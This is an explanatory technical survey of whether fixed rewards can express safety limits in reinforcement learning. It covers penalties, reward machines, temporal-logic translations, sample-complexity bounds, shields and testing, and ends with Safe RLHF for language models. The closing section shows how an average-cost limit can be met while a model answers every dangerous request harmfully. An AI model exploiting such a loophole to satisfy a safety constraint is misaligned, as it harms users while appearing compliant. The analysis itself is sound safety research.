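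The penalty acts as a memory because, unless it has hit zero, it equals $\eta$ times the number of failures beyond the permitted 5%. The designer therefore can't stop the updates and keep the current policy, which takes either the fast route every time or the slow route every time. Choosing at random among all the policies used so far would work. But if the policies are neural networks, storing every version is impractical, and averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

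More common methods adjust the policy and the multiplier together during training, and they have the same difficulty. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent must take the costly action at least half the time. When the policy changes quickly and the multiplier slowly, the multiplier converges but the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. With the speeds reversed, the policy settles at one half, slowly and after many oscillations. Szepesvári remarks that nearly all the papers on learning in constrained MDPs that use two speeds choose the first version, in which the policy doesn't converge.

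*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* gets a similar result with a reward that is a fixed function of a larger state. The state includes a running record $z$ of how well the agent is meeting the constraint. The reward includes the difference $\Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$, where $z'$ is the record after the step and $\Phi$ is a fixed function called a potential. This added term is bounded, unlike a reward of minus infinity. When the differences are summed over many steps, the intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last records. The paper uses this to bound both the lost task reward and the violation of the constraint.

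A fixed reward and a long record of past deliveries can therefore keep the failure rate close to a limit for a robot that makes thousands of deliveries. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed finitely many states and runs that end, whereas the record can grow without bound during one endless run. But the specification now limits the failure rate over the robot's working life instead of the failure probability of a run, and a robot that makes only one delivery has no record to consult.

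### A second player that sets the reward

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a more limited result than the one its title suggests, that an ordinary reward can do everything a constraint can. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function $f$ of its occupancy measure $d$. Constrained MDPs are one example. Others are imitating an expert, where $f$ measures the distance from the expert's visits, and pure exploration, where the agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible.

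The method uses the fact that a well-behaved convex function is the upper edge of all the flat surfaces that lie below it:

$$f(d) = \max_\lambda \bigl(\lambda \cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ gives the slope of a surface and $f^*(\lambda)$ sets its height. For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising the expression in brackets is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $-\lambda$. The problem becomes a game. In each round, a "cost player" chooses $\lambda$ in response to the agent's previous policies, and the agent improves its policy for the resulting reward. The solution is the average of the agent's policies over all rounds.

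In the three-route example, suppose the cost player raises the penalty for failure by 2 after each round in which the robot chooses the fast route, and lowers it by 2 after each round in which it chooses the slow one. If the penalty starts at zero, the robot chooses the fast route for 20 rounds and then alternates between the two. After 100 rounds, it has chosen the fast route 60% of the time, and the average policy fails in 6% of runs. After 1,000 rounds, those figures are 51% and 5.1%. The robot can then stop learning and pick one of its 1,000 policies at random before each run. In general, Zahavy and colleagues show that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds when both players use suitable learning algorithms.

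So reward is enough in the sense that an algorithm that can only maximise rewards can solve the problem if something else keeps choosing the rewards. Zahavy and colleagues prove that no single stationary reward is enough in general. As with the coin toss, the obstacle is that the best policy may have to randomise, for example in pure exploration. The 5% limit is part of $f$, which the cost player uses and the agent has no access to. The method also relies on convexity. If the site manager bans randomising, the average of two permitted policies is no longer permitted, and the game's solution may be a policy the robot isn't allowed to use.

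### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state when certain events occur and gives a different reward function in each state. It suits rules about the order of events, such as "don't drive under the crane until the horn has sounded". Driving under the crane then earns a penalty before the horn sounds and zero reward afterward. If the designer adds the machine's state to the environment's state, the reward is Markov again, so the reward hypothesis holds for rules of this kind with the larger state.

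Memory can even help with a probability limit if the robot never randomises. In the earlier two-fork example, each shortcut carried a 4% risk, so the 5% limit allowed the robot to take at most one. No Markov reward could make exactly the three acceptable policies optimal. A reward machine can, because it records whether the robot has taken the first shortcut and gives −1 if the robot then takes the second. The three acceptable policies have value 0, and taking both shortcuts has value −0.96, because the robot survives the first one 96% of the time.

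The solution no longer works if the robot may randomise. If it tosses a separate coin at each fork, it fails in just under 4% of runs, which is acceptable. But in 24% of runs it takes one shortcut safely and then the other, so the reward machine gives this policy a value of −0.24, lower than the other acceptable policies. On the original three routes a reward machine makes no difference, because it is still in its initial state when the robot makes its only choice.

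## Can the reward be written before the environment is known?

The reward usually can't be written before the environment is known, because the penalties and discount factors that worked in earlier sections depended on the transition probabilities. People use reinforcement learning where nobody knows these probabilities. If the site manager did know them, a linear program would find the best policy under a 5% limit without any learning. A long-run average reward can encode rules such as "never fail" without the probabilities, but then no finite amount of experience guarantees a nearly optimal policy in every environment.

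### A penalty that suits one site and not the next

The parcel robot stops taking the fast route once the penalty for failure passes 40. That threshold is based on the fast route's 10% failure probability, and would change if the probability were different and everything else stayed the same.

| Fast route's failure probability | Penalty needed to deter the robot | Choice at a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
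| 0.20 | 18.75 | Slow |
| 0.10 | 40 | Slow |
| 0.06 | 66.7 | Fast, which breaks the limit |
| 0.03 | 133.3 | Fast, which the limit allows |

A penalty of 50 keeps the robot within the limit at the original site. On a site where the fast route is somewhat safer, the robot takes it and fails in 6% of runs. The robot exceeds the limit in this way whenever the fast route's risk of failure is between 5% and 8%.

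A designer who knows the task rewards could choose a penalty of $4/0.05 = 80$, which deters the robot from taking the fast route whenever that route's risk is above 5%. But this works only because the slow route never fails. If the slow route were closed and the other two routes failed in 5.1% and 4.9% of runs, the penalty would have to exceed $3/0.002 = 1{,}500$. The required penalty grows as the two risks get closer, so no finite penalty is enough on every site, even though the specification, "at most 5%", is the same on all of them.

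### Turning rules into rewards without the probabilities

Most of the theory on this question concerns rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The usual aim is to maximise the probability that a run satisfies the rule. For "always avoid the pit", this means making the probability of entering the pit as low as possible, rather than keeping it below a set limit.

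Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a designer can translate a rule into a reward without knowing the transition probabilities. The designer knows the states, the actions, the starting state and which statements are true in each state. For the translation to be correct, every policy that is optimal under the reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the rule, whatever the transition probabilities are.

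Their first theorem rules this out for discounted rewards, even when the rule is as simple as "eventually reach the goal". For some set of states, actions and labels, every discounted reward machine fails under some choice of transition probabilities, meaning that at least one of its optimal policies doesn't maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

The proof uses a choice between two options. The first leads straight to the goal, except for a small probability of a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with some small probability at each step. If both probabilities are zero, only the first option reaches the goal, so the reward must give it a higher discounted value by some margin. If both are instead tiny but positive, the discounted values hardly change, so the first option still has the higher value, although only the second is now certain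 to reach the goal eventually.

Discounting gives little weight to the second option's late successes, just as it earlier gave little weight to the late failures of a policy that was certain to fail. Letting the reward depend on more of the history doesn't help, since the proof already covers rewards that depend on all of it. Alur and colleagues add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety rules.

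Their second theorem is that a translation does exist for "eventually reach" and "always avoid" if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The reward for "always avoid" is essentially the average-reward measure of safety described earlier.

The third theorem shows that, for rules such as "visit the charging station infinitely often", no single reward machine that reads only the labels works in every environment. A robot that visits the station once every million steps satisfies the rule, but its average reward can be almost the same as if it never visited. Maximizing average reward may then favor a gamble that leads to constant visits with probability 0.99, and to none otherwise, over these rare but certain visits. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine could succeed if the designer built it for particular states and actions.

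*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a designer can write the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, as long as the reward has memory. The result covers all ω-regular rules, which are the rules on infinite runs that a finite-state machine can check, including any rule written in LTL. To see why memory is needed, suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise drive in circles forever. Under a memoryless reward, a car that visits once and then circles has the same long-run average reward as one that only circles, because a single visit doesn't change the average. No memoryless reward can therefore distinguish the two, even if the designer knows every probability.

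The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The reward machine tracks progress on the rule and identifies loops in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying it. It gives 1 per step for following such a loop and 0 otherwise. It also fixes one action for each state of the loop, because otherwise the agent could earn the full reward by circling in a smaller part of the loop that doesn't satisfy the rule. The paper then drops the assumption that the designer knows which transitions are possible.

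Many earlier translations had a setting to tune, such as a discount factor. According to Alur and colleagues, two of these are guaranteed to have a high enough value of the setting for each environment, but that value depends on the unknown probabilities, and in practice people pick a large default. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such schemes as correct only in an "unreachable limit". Both descriptions are fair, because each environment has a finite setting that works but no single setting works in all of them. The same paper notes that an early translation from 2014 was not entirely correct, which other researchers showed with counterexamples five years later.

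People also write rewards directly from a rule and accept an imperfect match. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for the margin by which a run satisfies its specification, such as how far the robot stays from a pit. They prove that a policy with the highest return satisfies the specification with probability 1 if the environment is deterministic and a run with a positive margin is possible from every starting state. This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy keeps a metre away from the pit in 90% of runs and only just falls in otherwise, while another always keeps 20 centimetres away. The average margin is about 90 centimetres for the first and 20 for the second, so the reward favours the policy that sometimes falls in.

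### How much experience is enough?

A correct translation doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn the policy in a reasonable time. Suppose a robot can either wait at the depot, where it is perfectly safe, or leave and face a 90% risk of failure. It should wait. But if waiting carries even a one-in-a-billion risk per step, a robot that waits forever is certain to fail, so it should leave at once. No practical test could distinguish the two cases. Alur and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the best policy for a slightly different environment is certain to fail in the original.

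Discounted rewards don't have this sensitivity, because a small enough error in the probabilities causes only a small loss. This is useful, but it is also why they can't replace safety rules. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of "always stay safe" into discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for safety. This holds even if the designer may add states and actions, as long as each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the old one.

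They also prove that no algorithm is "PAC-MDP" for safety rules (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With a chosen high probability, a PAC-MDP algorithm would output a policy that isn't nearly optimal only a limited number of times. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the rule, and the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the transition probabilities.

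Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable by reinforcement learning if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number of steps $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies it. PAC-learnable here means that one algorithm works in all environments. For any $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it must find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of states and actions.

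The proof of the negative half compares two environments. In each, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ per attempt, the other leads to a bad state with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess. The number of samples must therefore satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\alpha)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

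For 90% confidence ($\alpha = 0.1$), the agent needs at least 161 samples if $p = 0.01$, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown, no number of samples is always enough. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on this example, with $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for 90% success rose steeply as $p$ fell.

These two results show a limit of the goal more than of rewards, because they apply to any learning algorithm, including one that never uses a reward. They also depend heavily on "always" covering an unbounded number of steps. "Never fall in the first 500 steps" is finitary, and so is "never fall" if every run ends within a known number of steps, as the parcel robot's do. Yang and colleagues list other ways around the results. For example, an algorithm can give a guarantee if it knows the smallest transition probability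 in the environment, or it can report whatever accuracy it has reached, which may be none.

### Probability limits in an unknown environment

All these rules are for maximizing a probability. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) deals with thresholds on the probability itself, such as "reach the depot as often as possible while avoiding the pit in at least 90% of runs". The first version, from November 2025, covered ω-regular goals and constraints. It guaranteed that the learned policy becomes optimal as experience grows without bound, but gave no guarantee for any finite amount. It also translated these problems into average-reward problems, which removed the ω-regular logic but kept the threshold as a separate constraint on a second average.

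The revised version gives finite guarantees for a narrower class of goals, in which the agent must keep returning to certain states. The best policy may need one extra bit of memory. For example, an agent that must keep visiting two places has to remember where it went last if a fixed rule at the fork would always send it to the same one. With that bit added to the state, the agent only needs to choose randomly between two deterministic policies at the start of the run.

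To learn such a policy, the algorithm must know a bound $B$ on the average time before a run settles into its long-run behaviour. It also needs a lower bound $p$ on certain transition probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it then needs

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{B}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples for each state and action. For a limit on the probability of ever reaching a failure state the agent can't leave, the first term disappears. With $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that makes about a million samples per state-action pair. The agent may also exceed the limit by $\epsilon$, so a designer who needs a true 5% would ask for 4%.

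This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues. In their two environments the average wait is $1/p$ steps, so an agent that knows $B$ also knows that $p$ can't be tiny. The method assumes a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, which a robot on a real building site doesn't have. But the designer can write down the 5% limit and a rough bound on time without knowing how risky any route is, whereas choosing the right penalty requires knowing those risks.

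### Rules about what could happen

Some safety rules depend on the environment even more directly. "Never enter a state from which failure is possible" restricts where the robot may go because of what could happen there, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such a rule a modal task in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A modal reward is a function $R(s,a,\tau)$ of the state, the action and the transition function $\tau$, which gives the probability of each next state. An ordinary reward does not take $\tau$ as an input.

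They prove in Theorem 3 that, for any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does this for every transition function unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This second claim is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that some ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment. The important question is whether useful safety rules are vacuous.

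A rule against going where failure is possible can't be written as a reward before the environment is known. Suppose a path runs beside an excavation at two sites, and only one site has a guard rail. Stepping left at the other means falling in. One robot walks straight along the path and another takes a longer way round. Neither ever steps left, so each robot visits the same states and takes the same actions at both sites. Any reward that depends only on states and actions therefore gives each robot the same value at both sites. But the rule requires the detour where there is no rail, while the shorter path is better where there is one. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can't express the rule either, because its formulas describe only what happens during a run, not what could have happened.

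Skalse and Abate argue that such rules can make a robot more robust. A simulator may underestimate how often the robot slips, and a robot trained only to avoid falling will then walk too close to the edge. If the robot instead avoids every place from which it could fall, the simulator's error matters less. The drawback is that the robot must be more cautious, and many building sites may have no place where failure is impossible.

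They think it helps little that a reward exists for each environment, because the designer would have to list by hand every state from which failure is possible. In their view, a method that needs a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning. That seems too strict, since an agent can learn a model from experience and compute the list itself. But the designer has then supplied a rule for producing rewards rather than a reward. The previous section's reward for announcing the odds of each route was also modal in this sense, because it used each route's failure probability.

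### The information a safe reward must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a different obstacle. In their model, the designer's true preferences are themselves a reward $r^*$, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write $r^*$ down in full, so the agent receives a substitute, $\hat r$, which the designer fixes before the environment is known. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximises $\hat r$.

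They compare the result with two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen without any information, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other, $\bar V$, is the average true value when a perfectly capable agent maximises the best reward chosen without any information. They assume that $\bar V$ is close to zero and much lower than the first baseline, because such an agent would rearrange the world for no good reason. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

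Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, with which a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over environments. To keep the expected value at or above the threshold, $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right).$$

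Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation that goes with $\bar V$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities. Roughly, the divergence grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears because any one safe outcome may be out of reach in the actual environment, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

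Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent that runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the reward might need millions or billions of alternatives. The bound is very sensitive to these figures. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$, the divergence is only about 2.3 bits. Even if $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the reward then needs about 290 megabytes, an ordinary size for a data set. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if acceptable outcomes are about as rare as a fair coin landing heads trillions of times in a row.

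The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members share the same value. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ now refers to reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments. Broad groups help a great deal, however. With only two groups, "in the pit" and "not in the pit", a capable robot can nearly always reach the good one, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. Both theorems also assume that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable.

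The obstacle here is the amount of information, since a perfect reward, $r^*$, exists by assumption and a designer with unlimited time could write it down. By contrast, a 5% limit can be specified in one line, but in most environments no reward can express it, however much information the reward contains. A designer could face both problems at once, and more data would help only with the first.

Marklund and colleagues see two ways to reduce the danger. One is to limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by keeping it close to a harmless starting policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, some substitute reward with very little information then does better than the uninformed baseline. The other is to keep correcting the reward after the agent starts work, which their theorems don't cover. The parcel robot's adjustable penalty from the previous section is a simple example. It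 finds the right level on any site in the table above, but only after the robot has failed a number of times.

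## How do explicit safety limits perform when they are tested?

Agents trained with an explicit limit usually have far fewer failures than agents trained on the task reward alone, and the designer doesn't have to search for the right penalty. But a well-chosen penalty sometimes works just as well, and many agents trained under a limit still exceed it, especially when it is as strict as 1%. The largest experiments also don't satisfy the assumptions of the proofs behind their methods.

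### Why researchers turned to limits

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and argued for separating safety from the task. It gives two reasons not to rely on a penalty. First, nobody can tell which penalty will achieve a safety requirement before training the agent. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces safe behaviour does nothing to limit accidents during training.

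They also appeal to the reward hypothesis, reasoning that if rewards can describe all goals, cost functions can describe a vast range of limits. They think a single signal can express each requirement, but they reject combining the task and safety in one fixed reward.

One objection is that a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward, so limits only move the design problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply with the conjecture that a limit may be easier to reuse. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

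Safety Gym has 18 main environments, with a new random layout in every episode. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final agent's task performance, whether it meets the limit, and the total cost accumulated during training. They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions whose penalty adapts during training, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty at every update. To their surprise, CPO did worse than the adaptive penalties. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so an agent could enter a hazard in every episode and still comply.

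Stated limits save more work when there are several rules. If a designer tries seven penalty weights for each of three rules, testing every combination takes 343 training runs. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) instead have the designer state how often each behaviour may occur, and their algorithm adjusts the weights during a single training run. They tested this on video game characters.

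### Correcting each training update

Mestres and colleagues, whose summed costs the section on discounting described, apply the limit to every update of the policy. PPO first proposes a direction $\xi$ in which to change the policy's parameters. The method accepts it if

$$\alpha \hat V + \hat g \cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient of that amount, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Otherwise it takes the nearest direction that satisfies the condition. When the policy is well within its limit, $\hat V$ is very negative and almost any moderate change is allowed. When it is over the limit, only changes that reduce the cost are.

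The researchers trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone in ten-second simulated episodes, then ran the policies on the real robots without further training.

| Task | Unsafe if | Limit | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body too low, tilted or off balance | 0.10 | Far fewer violations than PPO, similar final reward |
| Squatting | Body below 0.4 m | 0.10 | Respected the height limit; PPO did not |
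| Crawling | Body or head above 0.2 m | 0.10 | Respected the height limit; PPO did not |
| Drone flight | Within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the arena's edge | 0.05 | Few violations, task return comparable to PPO |

The paper plots the violation rates but does not list them, so it is hard to tell how close each policy came to its limit. Because the algorithm limits the summed cost, a limit of 0.10 over 500 steps allows only about one unsafe step in 5,000.

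Squatting is the most informative task because Mestres and colleagues also tested CPO, PPO with an adaptive penalty, and PPO with several fixed penalties on it. Their method was safer than both CPO and the adaptive penalty, and it achieved higher reward than CPO and about the same reward as the adaptive penalty. PPO with the right fixed penalty did about as well on both safety and reward, but stating the limit explicitly meant that nobody had to find that penalty, which varied a lot from task to task.

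In the drone task, PPO was trained with penalties for collisions and for coming too close to obstacles, but it still gave up safety for a higher return. Training became unstable when the researchers raised the penalties. They say their own method needed little tuning here, but one of its settings, the constant $\alpha$, was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid.

Under the accompanying theorem, a policy that starts within the limit will, with high probability, exceed it by at most a small margin throughout training. If the policy starts outside the limit, the excess is multiplied by $1-\alpha h$ at each update, where $h$ is the step size, until it falls to that margin. In the squatting experiment, $\alpha h$ is 0.00001, so over roughly 6,000 updates the theorem guarantees only about a 6% reduction in any initial excess.

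The guarantee also requires many runs per update. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters. If each component of the estimated gradient can be as large as 1 and the sampling error must stay below 0.1, each update would need about 800 million runs for the guarantee to hold through all 6,000 updates with 94% confidence. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet this requirement and that the policies were much safer than the theory guarantees.

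### A backup policy that takes over

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, let the task policy propose any action but control which actions the agent takes. They train a backup policy solely to avoid failure. Before each step, a "shield" estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action and follows the backup policy afterwards. If that probability is below the risk budget for the step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. For rules that depend on history, they enlarge the state in the same way as for a reward machine.

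The probability of failure stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk from the start and the budgets for all steps together add up to at most $\epsilon$. Their main safety theorem requires only that the budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$ and that the backup policy's starting risk is below $\epsilon$. That isn't quite enough, because the proof leaves out risks that the backup policy runs before the task policy takes over. Suppose the parcel robot has a 5% limit, a run of 100 steps and a budget of 0.0005 per step. It first has to cross a slippery ramp, where it falls with probability 0.04 whatever it does. The shield hands the ramp to the backup policy, and the task policy then takes a risk of 0.00049, which is within budget, on each of the other 99 steps. The robot fails in about 8.5% of runs.

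Goodall and Belardinelli tested three versions on small environments with a finite number of states. One is given the transition probabilities, one estimates them from experience, and one learns the risk of each action directly. The figures below are averages over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs. The limit on the probability of failure was 4% in Media Streaming and 1% in Mini Pacman.

| Method | Media Streaming: failures | Return | Mini Pacman: failures | Return |
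|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no limit | 100% | −0.02 | 60.4% | 0.989 |
| Q-learning, tuned penalty | 2.5% | −22.3 | 11.7% | 0.925 |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | 1.0% | −25.0 | 10.9% | 0.978 |
| CPO | 4.3% | −23.2 | 2.7% | 0.485 |
| Shield, learned risks | 3.9% | −21.7 | 10.6% | 0.912 |
| Shield, learned probabilities | 1.5% | −22.9 | 1.6% | 0.063 |
| Shield, known probabilities | 4.9% | −21.4 | 0.3% | 0.995 |

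In Media Streaming, the shield with learned risks used almost all the permitted risk and earned more than any other method that met the limit. The shield with known probabilities slightly exceeded the limit, by about as much as chance could explain. In Mini Pacman, an agent that knew the probabilities could meet the limit and earn the highest return. Without them, the agent either exceeded the limit tenfold or lost nearly all its reward and still slightly exceeded the limit.

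Each of the two learning versions of Goodall and Belardinelli's method met the safety limit in five of nine tasks, fewer than their claim that the method matches the required safety "in almost all cases" suggests. Q-learning with a tuned penalty met the limit in four, and PPO with an adaptive penalty in three. Success depended mostly on how strict the limit was. Both versions of their method met all four limits of 4% or 5%, but each met only one of the five limits of 1%.

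The theory explains why strict limits are hard to learn. The version that estimates transition probabilities has a guarantee once it has tried every action in every state often enough. For an environment with 100 states and four actions, a budget of 0.0005 per step and a ten-step look-ahead, the formula in the proof requires more than ten billion tries of each action in each state.

For tasks with camera images, the agent instead learns a neural network model of its environment and simulates 512 continuations before each step. On PointGoal2, a Safety Gym task, the shield cut the share of unsafe steps from 18.8% to 2.1%, but the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9. On the easier PointGoal1, unsafe steps fell from 5.6% to 0.5% and the return from 22.2 to 17.3. The budget was 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee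 for a whole episode.

### Allowing for prediction errors

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) check a policy after training it. A neural network predicts the states the policy will pass through from a given start. The researchers compare its predictions with 1,000 real runs and choose error margins wide enough for 90% of runs to stay inside them at every step. This technique, called conformal prediction, works even if the network is inaccurate, but a less accurate network needs wider margins. A starting state passes the check if the predicted path, with its margins, never touches an unsafe state.

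If $V$ out of $N$ random starting states pass, the probability of a safe run is at least

$$\left(\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\eta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of runs that the margins may miss and $\eta$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The experiments used $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$. Even if every start passes, the bound is then only 82.9%, so it can't confirm a failure probability below about 17%. For a 5% limit, Ma and colleagues could set both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ to 0.02, but they would need nearly 20,000 starting states, all of which would have to pass despite the wider margins.

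The theorem assumes that the margins are reliable for every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across them. The difference has little effect on the bound when nearly all starting states pass, because adding the two risks then gives almost the same bound.

They compared their method with five others on seven tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone past obstacles. For the pole, they could verify their policy over at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, one or two of the other methods matched the new method on safety, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, which earned very little reward. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, two of the others earned more reward but had weaker guarantees.

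Training minimises a fixed weighted sum of the task loss (weight 1), the size and reliability of the margins (0.5) and a safety loss (1). The safety loss is in effect a penalty, so training does not enforce a limit. Only the later check gives a probability.

### Unstable penalties and misleading averages

Szepesvári's simulation showed that an adaptive penalty can make the policy swing between extremes instead of settling. Goodall and Belardinelli tested one in the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers. Their rule prohibited surfacing without a diver, running out of oxygen and being hit. Good players already avoid all three, so the rule should have reduced the agent's return only slightly. But the agent with an adaptive penalty broke the rule 9.8 times per 10,000 steps and had a return of 706, compared with 5.3 violations and a return of 2,440 for an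 agent with no limit. On Safety Gym, the same method had more trouble reducing violations than the shield did, which Goodall and Belardinelli attributed to fluctuating penalties.

Most of these methods also fail during training. An adaptive penalty rises only after failures, and a shield that learns the risks lets dangerous actions through until its estimates improve. Of the three shields, only the one given the transition probabilities has a guarantee from the first episode. Failures during training matter less in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world.

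A third problem is that researchers often report averages over steps. On PointGoal1, the shielded agent was unsafe in 0.5% of steps, or an average of five per episode. It might have spent five steps in a hazard in every episode, or 500 steps in one episode out of a hundred. The failure probability would be 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

### How many runs confirm a limit?

If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on $p$ after $n$ runs without a failure. A tester needs 59 runs without a failure to confirm a limit of 5%, and 299 to confirm a limit of 1%. Confirming the aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure.

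A limit of 5% is therefore easy to test on a real robot that is much safer than the limit requires. Fifty-nine of the drone's ten-second episodes would take about ten minutes. Mestres and colleagues report that the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but don't say how many times it flew.

A single failure raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, and policies close to the limit need far more runs. The parcel robot's medium route fails in 4% of runs, and it would take more than a thousand runs to have a reasonable chance of confirming that this is below 5%. The best permitted policy, a coin toss between the fast and slow routes, has a failure probability of exactly 5%, so no number of runs can be expected to show that it is below the limit. A designer who wants to confirm that a policy is below the limit has to aim for a lower failure probability and give up some reward.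 For the parcel robot, aiming for 4% instead of 5% reduces the task reward from 8 to 7.6.

Testing many policies also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a team trains 20 policies that each fail in 6% of runs and gives each one the 59-run test, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. The team should then test the policy it selects again on new runs. Simulators make it easy to do many runs, but those runs measure only the failure rate in the simulator.

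### Limits on harmful answers from language models

The same question arises for language models in a simpler setting, where each prompt is a starting state and each answer is a run. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains two such models. One scores how helpful an answer is, and the other gives it a cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model is trained to maximise average helpfulness, with an adaptive penalty that keeps the average cost below a limit.

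"Safe RLHF" applied an adaptive penalty for harmful answers to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds of training. In the paper's evaluation, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. When the penalty's weight was fixed instead, extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adaptive penalty.

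The limit applies to the average over prompts, however, so safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary requests, whose answers have a cost of −2, and 10% ask for something dangerous, to which the model gives answers with a cost of 10. The average cost is

$$0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 10 = -0.8.$$

The model meets a limit of zero on average cost even though it gives a harmful answer to every dangerous request. If it made its ordinary answers more cautious still, it could give worse answers to the dangerous requests and still meet the limit. Whether it meets the limit also depends on the mix of requests, as with any limit on an average over starting states. If a quarter of users asked for something dangerous, the same answers would have an average cost of 1 and break the limit.

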